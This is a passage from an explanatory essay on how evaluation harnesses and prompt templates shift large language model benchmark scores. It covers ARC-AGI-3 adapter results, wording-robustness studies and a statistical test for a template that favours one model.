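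Wording is only a small part of what differs between the two setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups for an earlier model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories (compaction). The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting.

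| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting made little difference, and even the run with no reasoning effort scored higher than every standard run. That run presumably had little or no hidden reasoning to carry over, so most of its 61.5-point gain must have come from something else, perhaps the way the adapter handles long histories. Testing the two features separately would settle this.

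The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. ARC Prize says the adapter only manages what the model remembers and doesn't help it choose a move. A fairer claim is that the standard setup tests whether a model can solve the games while losing much of its earlier thinking.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) defends testing models in their best setup. It recommends OpenAI's own settings because they match how people use its products. OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning, whereas the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many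 output tokens.

ARC Prize defends the shared setup as an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers" and says a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with it. However, The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI interface that lacked some features. If rivals' interfaces offered those features by default, the shared setup would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

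Since September, ARC Prize has reported both results and labelled them on its leaderboard. Without labels, readers can easily compare figures from different setups. The *Results* table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, which suggests a gain of 92 points in two months. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points.

Similarly, the July results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Opus 5, then the highest score on the leaderboard. But OpenAI used the public games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had also done better in the official harness (13.3%, against 7.8% on the leaderboard), and it didn't report a run of Opus 5 with comparable settings.

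### Whether newer models are steadier

*CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of mathematical questions still affects recent models' performance. A program generates counting problems, such as how many ways four items can be drawn from a set and arranged with one item immediately before another, and a solver computes the exact answers. The program writes the problems in stiff template language, so the researchers also produced natural rewrites and used the solver to check that each one kept the same structure. The table shows the results on 300 pairs of original and rewritten problems.

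| Model | Template | Rewrite | Both right | Right on only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% | 3.5% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. The paper lists GPT-5.5's change on the rewrites as −1.96 points, but the accuracies in the paper show a rise. No model's overall score moved by more than two points, and the ranking was the same under both wordings. However, the weaker models answered one version correctly and the other incorrectly in about one in seven pairs, compared with one in 29 for GPT-5.5.

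Part of GPT-5.5's advantage is due to its accuracy, because a model that gets nearly everything right has few chances to change its verdict. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, is 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.54 for GPT-5.1, 0.61 for Gemini and 0.71 for GPT-5.5. The models keep the same order, but the differences between them are much smaller, and GPT-5.5's figure is based on only about ten changed verdicts. The experiment is good evidence that stronger models' scores depend less on wording, but weaker evidence that this is due to anything besides making fewer mistakes.

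Some of the changed verdicts may not be due to the wording. The researchers set the temperature to 0, but commercial models' answers can still vary between runs, and the paper doesn't report rerunning the original prompt for comparison. They also limited replies to 4,096 tokens and counted any reply without a readable number as wrong. A rewritten prompt that led to longer reasoning could therefore make a model run out of tokens before giving an answer it would otherwise have got right.

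*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, by Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (July 2026), suggests that stability also depends on the kind of question. They compared multiple-choice questions that have a correct answer, from MMLU and two other sets, with questions about political opinions and values. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and measured consistency, the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer to a question.

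| What changed | Objective questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Paraphrased instruction | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Near-synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 94.3% | 92.8% |

Across all seven kinds of change, consistency averaged 84.9% on objective questions and 78.7% on belief-style ones. This makes sense, because a model that knows the answer to a factual question should keep giving it, whereas a model with no settled opinion may treat the wording as a cue. These figures don't directly measure accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

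The figures for option order look too low. A question's consistency can't be lower than the share of its variants that the model answered correctly, so an average of 48.5% would mean that the models got at most 48.5% of the objective questions right when the options were shuffled. But one of the three objective sets is ARC, and Gemma-2 scored about 90% on ARC-Challenge when Hua and colleagues used a judge. One possible cause is that the analysis compared letters without adjusting for the options' new positions, which would make a model that always chose the same option look inconsistent. The paper describes converting substituted labels back to the original options, but for shuffled options it mentions only tracking the correct answer, which belief-style questions don't have.

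Without option order, the averages are about 91% and 86%, so the gap between the two kinds of question is smaller but still there. Kamal and colleagues don't say exactly which models they tested, so their results can't show whether robustness has improved over time.

Together with the HELM results, these experiments suggest that rewording affects recent models' scores less on questions with definite answers, at least when the models can reason before they reply. The ARC-AGI-3 results show no such decline in the effect of the rest of the setup. In tasks that take hundreds of steps, how memory is handled can affect scores more than any change in wording.

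### Why unequal robustness still biases a comparison

Suppose that every model has a best score and loses some points under any less suitable prompt. For models A and B under prompt i, the measured gap is

gap = (best of A − best of B) + (loss of B under i − loss of A under i)

A prompt preserves the gap between two models' best scores only if it lowers both scores by the same amount. Suppose models A and B can both reach 90%, but a typical prompt lowers A's score by 1 point and B's by 6. A tester who picks a prompt at random will, on average, find A 5 points ahead. With a prompt tuned for B, B scores 90% and A about 89%.

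Averaging scores over many prompts gives a more precise estimate of the 5-point gap but doesn't remove it. Whether the gap counts as bias depends on the question being asked. Model A is better for customers who write their own prompts, but the gap is misleading for a developer who will tune the prompt or a researcher who wants to know which model can reason better.

Kamal and colleagues found strong statistical evidence that the models differed in which prompt changes affected them (p < 10⁻¹⁰⁰). With so many replies, however, even small differences would be statistically significant. If the option-order data contain an error, that error could account for some of the effect.

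Small changes in score can matter when they go in opposite directions. In the CombEval results, Gemini 3 Flash gained 1.9 points from the rewrites and GPT-5.1 lost 2.0, so Gemini's lead grew from 5.1 points to 9.0. With 300 pairs, that change could be due to chance. But a shift of four points would be enough to reorder many leaderboards, because the leading models are often closer together than that. The gap between two models can also change when only one of them is sensitive to the prompt. If GPT-5.5 scored the same under every prompt, its lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 would still depend on how well the prompt suited DeepSeek.

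## How to run a prompt sweep and test for a favoured template

In a prompt sweep, the tester runs the same questions under many templates and reports the distribution of scores. With two or more models, the sweep can also show whether the tester's chosen template favours one of them. The method is the same whether the headline figure is a score on a shared prompt, each model's best score or an average.

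### The procedure

1. Choose the main template and state what the sweep should find out.
2. Write the alternative templates before seeing any scores. Each should set the same task, and anything it tells the model about the test should be true.
3. Change one feature at a time, such as the option labels or an assurance that every question has an answer.
4. Try each template on a few spare questions and read the replies, to check that the scoring program can find the answers.
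5. Give every model the same questions under every template, with the same length limit and scoring rule.
6. Repeat some or all of the runs. Mix the templates in random order, so that a change in the service during the test affects all of them.
7. Label each reply as correct, wrong, an abstention, a policy refusal, unfinished or unreadable, and note any answer that came from a fallback model.
8. Tune templates only on questions that will not count towards the final scores, and spend the same effort on every model.
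9. Publish every template with its scores and non-answer counts, including the templates that did badly.

Writing the templates first matters because a tester who has seen the scores can easily find reasons to call a template with bad results unreasonable. Changing one feature at a time lets the tester trace a difference to its cause, which was impossible with StorySim's template 1 because it differed from most of the other templates in several ways. A sweep can also combine features. Three features with two settings each make eight templates, and the tester can measure each feature's effect by comparing the four templates that use one setting with the four that use the other. This design also shows whether a feature matters only in combination with another.

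Official guidance supports most of these steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide calls tuning on the reported questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It asks testers to record each change to a prompt, including changes made to reduce refusals, along with the reason for the change and its effect.

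The guide suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave only 40 to 59 questions for the final score, which is too few to separate most models. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. On a small benchmark, tuning on about 50 questions and keeping the rest for the final score would be better.

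In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template was the same for different models on only about 30% of datasets. Tuning a template on one model and using it for all of them may therefore favour that model.

### Why the best template looks better than it is

As the StorySim example showed, the best of several equally good templates owes its lead to luck. With 12 templates whose errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score is on average 1.63 standard errors above the true accuracy. For a model with 70% accuracy on 50 questions, the standard error is

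√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points

so the winning template should score about 10.6 points too high. The table shows the same calculation for other sweeps.

| Equally good templates tried | 50 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2 points | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 12 | 10.6 points | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 16.3 points | 8.1 points | 3.6 points |

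These figures would be right if each template had its own random set of questions. When all templates share the same questions, an easy set raises every score together and doesn't help any template win. Only the remaining errors count, and they depend on how often two templates give different verdicts on the same question. If that share is d and there are n questions, the best of 12 exceeds the truth by about

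1.63 × √(d / 2n)

If verdicts differ on 14% of 50 questions, about the rate for the weaker models in the CombEval experiment, the excess is 6.1 points. Sharing questions removes much of the bias, but the remaining 6.1 points exceeds the gap between many competing models.

Selection has an even larger effect when a tester picks the template to favour one model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts each. Choosing prompts to suit one model could put any of the six in first place, including models that ranked last with the default prompts. Embedding models don't write answers, so the effect may differ in size on reasoning benchmarks.

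The simplest remedy is to choose the best template on one set of questions and report its score on another. If questions are scarce, the tester can split them in half, choose a template on each half, score each choice on the other half and average the two scores. The average measures how well the selection method does, since a different template may win on each half.

### How often the winner changes

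*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the top-ranked prompt changes with the sample of questions. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, and tested three small open models on five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions. They ranked the prompts separately on each sample.

The overall ranking of prompts became fairly stable as the samples grew, but the top prompt still changed from sample to sample. On MMLU with 200 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.86 between samples, yet four different prompts came first in the five samples. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.60 and every sample had a different winner. Bad prompts stayed near the bottom, which kept the correlations high, while several good prompts with similar scores swapped places.

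This is often harmless to someone who only wants a good prompt, because any of the near-tied prompts will do. It matters more when a tester claims to have found the best prompt or reports the highest score as the model's ability.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by its average score minus a penalty for how much the score varies:

average − z × (standard deviation / √K)

where K is the number of samples and z sets the size of the penalty. They tested this rule with z = 1 by choosing a prompt on four samples and scoring it on the fifth. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the rule did better than choosing by average score in six, worse in four and equally well in eight. The paper says that the rule always matched or beat the average on GSM8K, but its results show a loss in two of the nine cases there. With only five samples per case, this is weak evidence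 for the rule. Testing the best few prompts again on more questions would probably help more.

Scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, were also strangely low. Qwen's averaged 23% to 31% when the prompt was chosen by average score. The prompts differed in their output constraints, so some may have scored higher because the scoring program could extract answers from more of the replies. Du and colleagues don't report non-answers separately.

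### The favoured-template test

The test compares the gap between two models under the main template with their average gap under the alternatives. If Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the models' scores under template j, template 1 is the main one and there are m templates in total, the statistic is

T = (A₁ − B₁) − average of (Aⱼ − Bⱼ) for j = 2, …, m

If T is zero, the main template gives the same gap as the average alternative. A positive T means the main template favours A, and a negative T means it favours B. A template that raises both models' scores by ten points has no effect on T.

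In this invented example, both models answer the same 1,000 questions under six templates.

| Template | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (main) | 78% | 70% | 8 |
| 2 | 71% | 72% | −1 |
| 3 | 70% | 71% | −1 |
| 4 | 72% | 73% | −1 |
| 5 | 69% | 70% | −1 |
| 6 | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Average of 2 to 6 | 70.8% | 71.6% | −0.8 |

T is 8 − (−0.8), or 8.8 points. Of these, 7.2 come from A doing better under template 1 than under the others, and 1.6 come from B doing worse. A tester who ran only template 1 would report a clear win for A, while one who ran only one of the other five would see a tie or a narrow lead for B.

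The non-answer counts help to explain A's gain. Suppose that A leaves 2% of questions unanswered under template 1 and 10% under the others. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is then 78/98, or 79.6%, under template 1 and 70.8/90, or 78.7%, under the others. If that accuracy had stayed at 78.7%, the drop in non-answers alone would have raised A's score from 70.8% to 77.1%. So about 6.3 of the 7.2 points come from A answering more questions.

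Template 1 isn't necessarily unfair, and it may be the better choice for comparing reasoning, because A's non-answers hide less of its ability under it. If B leaves 2% of questions unanswered under every template, its accuracy on the questions it answers is 71.4% under template 1 and 73.1% under the others. A then leads on this measure by 8.2 points under template 1 and 5.6 points under the others. The other templates may better predict how A will do for users who don't add refusal-avoidance wording.

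The example also shows why the tester should look at individual questions. Under template 1, A answered 80 more questions and got 72 more right. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, it got 90% of the newly answered questions right, compared with its usual 79%. Questions that a model hesitates over are usually harder than average, so this result would suggest that the non-answers were mostly unreadable replies or needless caution, or that template 1 also corrected some earlier mistakes. Comparing A's results on the questions it answered under both templates would distinguish these explanations.

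### What coming first is worth

A simple way to judge T is to rank the templates by A's lead. Suppose there are 12 templates, the tester chose the main one in advance, and it has no special effect. Each template is then equally likely to rank first, so the main one has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%. Ranking first therefore doesn't meet the usual 5% standard, however large the lead is. With the six templates in the example, the chance is 1 in 6. Ranking first meets the standard only with at least 20 templates.

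The rule works only if the tester named the template beforehand. One of the 12 always comes first, so picking out the template with the largest lead afterwards proves nothing. The alternatives also have to be a fair sample of reasonable templates, because 11 near-copies of one template wouldn't be 11 independent comparisons.

Ranking ignores the size of the lead, which the individual questions can help to judge. For each question, the tester calculates A's result minus B's under the main template, then subtracts the average of the same difference under the others. If both models are right under template 1, but only B is right under the other five, the question's value is 0 − (−1), or 1. The average of these values is T, and its standard error is

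SE(T) = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the values and n is the number of questions. If s is 0.5 in the example, the standard error is 1.6 points and the 95% confidence interval for T runs from 5.7 to 11.9 points. The effect would almost certainly appear again on new questions of the same kind with these six templates. Whether template 1 is unusual among all reasonable templates is still uncertain, since the tester tried only five others.

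This is a paired error, because it compares results on the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired errors for comparing models, since questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. He also warns against treating several answers to one question as independent, so although each model in the example gives 6,000 replies, the sample size is still 1,000.

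If a company publishes only its total scores, a reader can't calculate the paired standard error of the gap between two models but can estimate it. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that on most benchmarks this error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance.

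With more than two models, each pair has its own T, and testing many pairs will produce some false alarms. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for differences among all the models, which gives the same result as the paired test for two models. Another option is a mixed model, a regression that can estimate the effects of questions, templates and language models together. NIST, the US standards institute, applied mixed models to results from 22 language models and found that this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

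None of these methods makes a tiny test informative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual standard-error formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. On a 15-question mathematics competition, those formulas produced some error bars with zero width and others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

### One hundred runs of the same question

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a difference between two templates may be ordinary variation between runs. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in the Wharton School's *Prompting Science Report 1*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times under each of four prompts, for a total of 158,400 replies. The answers varied even at a temperature of 0.

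The baseline prompt asked for the correct answer in a set form ("The correct answer is …"). The unformatted prompt left out that request. Of the other two prompts, one began with "Please answer the following question" and the other with "I order you to answer the following question". Meincke and colleagues used three separate thresholds for passing a question, which required the model to get it right in all 100 runs, at least 90 or at least 51. The table shows the baseline's lead over the unformatted prompt, in percentage points.

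| Correct runs needed to pass | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 8.6 | 12.1 |
| At least 90 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| At least 51 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Both leads are statistically significant when all 100 runs must be right, but neither is when a majority is enough. Requiring 100 correct runs magnifies small differences in reliability. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 37% chance of getting all 100 runs right, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. A single unreadable reply also fails the question. The baseline may therefore have made replies slightly more consistent or easier to read without helping the model solve more questions.

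The report concludes that formatting consistently matters, but its other results make the cause uncertain. By its description, the polite and commanding prompts changed only the opening and kept the request for a set format. But under the strictest standard, they did about as well as the unformatted prompt and significantly worse than the baseline. If they did keep the request, the set format alone can't explain the baseline's lead. Publishing the exact text of every prompt would show whether they kept it.

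Accuracy on individual questions sometimes changed a lot. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" than with "I order" on one question, and 63 points less often on another. Among 198 questions, we would expect chance to produce some of the ten largest differences in each direction, but with 100 runs per prompt, it can't explain the biggest ones.

Meincke and colleagues say that these differences become negligible when averaged over the whole benchmark. That is fair for GPT-4o alone, but not for the comparison between the two models. By the majority standard, GPT-4o's pass rate was 4.0 points higher with "I order" than with "Please", while GPT-4o mini's was 6.6 points lower. Switching from the polite prompt to the commanding one widened GPT-4o's lead by 10.6 points.

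The standard error of that change, calculated from the published confidence intervals, is about 3 points if the two models' errors are independent. The change may therefore reflect a favoured template, but it is the largest of 18 such comparisons (six pairs of prompts under three standards), so the test needs to be repeated on new questions.

Few testers need 100 runs. Repeating a question reduces the variation between runs, but it can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest gap a test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it above 6 points. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs because it can change the model's average score as well as its consistency.

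Measuring how often a model fails to answer also takes repeated runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small Llama model on safety prompts with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. For about 7.5% of prompts, a single reply disagreed with the majority verdict on whether the model refuses, and the paper recommends at least three runs. The figure may differ for ordinary reasoning questions, but a tester who runs each of two templates only once could mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

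### Estimating 100 templates from partial data

Running 100 templates on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million replies per model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval, which runs a small share of these and predicts the rest. Its simplest version borrows a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

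Here θᵢ measures how much template i helps the model, and βⱼ measures how hard question j is. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If θᵢ is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. PromptEval works as follows:

1. It picks pairs of templates and questions at random, while keeping the number of questions per template and the number of templates per question roughly equal.
2. The tester runs those pairs and scores the replies.
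3. PromptEval finds the values of θ and β that best fit the results.
4. For each template, it combines the real results with predicted probabilities for the questions that the template didn't get.
5. It reports the distribution of the estimated scores, including the median and the best and worst few per cent.

With 200 replies and 100 templates, each template gets only two questions, so its own results are very weak evidence of how well it performs. More advanced versions therefore also use the template's features, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its wording, to draw on results from similar templates.

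On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates with about as many replies as two single-template runs, or 2% of the replies needed to test every template in full. The median took the fewest replies to estimate and the best and worst templates' scores took more, so a run with very few replies is better for finding a typical score than for measuring the spread.

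The Rasch model assumes that a better template improves the chances of a correct answer on every question. The Wharton results contradict this, since "Please" helped a lot on some questions and hurt a lot on others. PromptEval can still estimate averages well when such effects cancel out, and it was tested on real data that presumably contained them. But the proof that its estimates approach the true distribution assumes that the Rasch model is correct.

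For a favoured-template test, the safest approach is to run the main template on every question and use PromptEval only to estimate the average score on the alternatives. Both models should get the same pairs of templates and questions.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 templates on 15 open models. Within a single MMLU subject, the spread in scores across templates averaged around 10 points for most models, and the best templates differed between models. The spread was much smaller when scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct then came first under every template. The top model on a large benchmark can therefore stay the same across templates even if the top model on individual subjects changes.

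### How many templates are enough

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose the number of templates before testing all the models. The tester first sets an acceptable error, for which the paper suggests one percentage point with 90% confidence. The tester then runs one cheap reference model on many prompt versions, such as 100, and treats its average score across them as the true score. Next, the tester draws many random subsets of each size and finds the smallest size at which at least 90% of the subset averages fall within one point of the full average. Finally, the tester runs every model on that many randomly chosen versions.

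In practice, the rule is slightly stricter than 90%. It requires every error in the middle 90%, ranked by size, to be below one point, so only the top 5% of errors can reach one point or more.

The required number depends heavily on the model. On GPQA Diamond, the published variances correspond to standard deviations across prompts of about 1.7 points for Grok-3, 3.2 for Llama-3.3-70B and 7.1 for DeepSeek-V3. For an average within one point 95% of the time, the usual formula gives

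number of templates = (1.96 × standard deviation / 1 point)²

or about 12, 38 and 196 templates. (Lior and colleagues' method gives lower numbers when the answer is close to 100, because large subsets of the same 100 versions are bound to resemble the whole.) Lior and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the reference model. If a tester ran 38 templates on DeepSeek-V3 because they were enough for Llama, the error could be about 2.3 points.

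They found that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper limit for Llama-3.3-70B, so a cheap model can sometimes stand in for an expensive one. But these models are from the same family, and the DeepSeek result shows that a reference model can badly underestimate how many templates an unrelated model needs. A tester should check each model's standard deviation after the first ten or so templates and add more where it is high.

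The method is also much less useful for estimating the spread than the average. It applies the same error limit of 0.01 to the variance, but the largest variance in the paper's main results is only 0.0051, so nearly any estimate would pass. A tester who wants to know how bad the worst templates are needs a separate target.

### Costs and a minimum sweep

The number of replies is models × templates × questions × runs. The worked example needs 12,000 replies with one run each. Lior and colleagues list total costs of $60 to $420 per model for the five large models they tested on three benchmarks. A similar sweep could cost far more with a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per question.

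*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times, but *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) advises against any fixed number. It recommends starting with a few runs and adding more until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. The stopping rule has to be based on precision because a tester who keeps adding runs until one model's lead is significant will eventually get that result by chance.

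A pilot can show whether repeats are worth running. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes running 100 randomly chosen questions ten times each, then comparing the variation between runs of the same question with the variation between questions. More repeats add little once the between-run variation, divided by the number of runs per question, is much smaller than the between-question variation.

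For two models and a small budget, a reasonable minimum is 200 questions and six templates, with three runs of the main template and one of each alternative, for a total of 3,200 replies. The main template gets the extra runs because its random variation affects T in full, whereas the variation of the other five is averaged. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, the replies would cost $32 at 1,000 tokens each, or $320 at 10,000 tokens each.

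If the question values have a standard deviation of 0.4, this sweep has an 80% chance of detecting a T of about 8 points. It would probably detect an effect as large as the one in the worked example. Detecting a T of 2 points would take about 3,100 questions.

A tester who can't collect 3,200 replies can run the main template once on all 200 questions and divide the questions among the five alternatives, 40 each, with the same division for both models. This takes 800 replies and still estimates T without bias, although each alternative's score will be very rough. The standard error is about 4.6 points, so the test would reliably detect only a T of around 13 points or more. If the result is not significant, the tester can rule out a very large advantage but should treat a lead of a few points as unproven.
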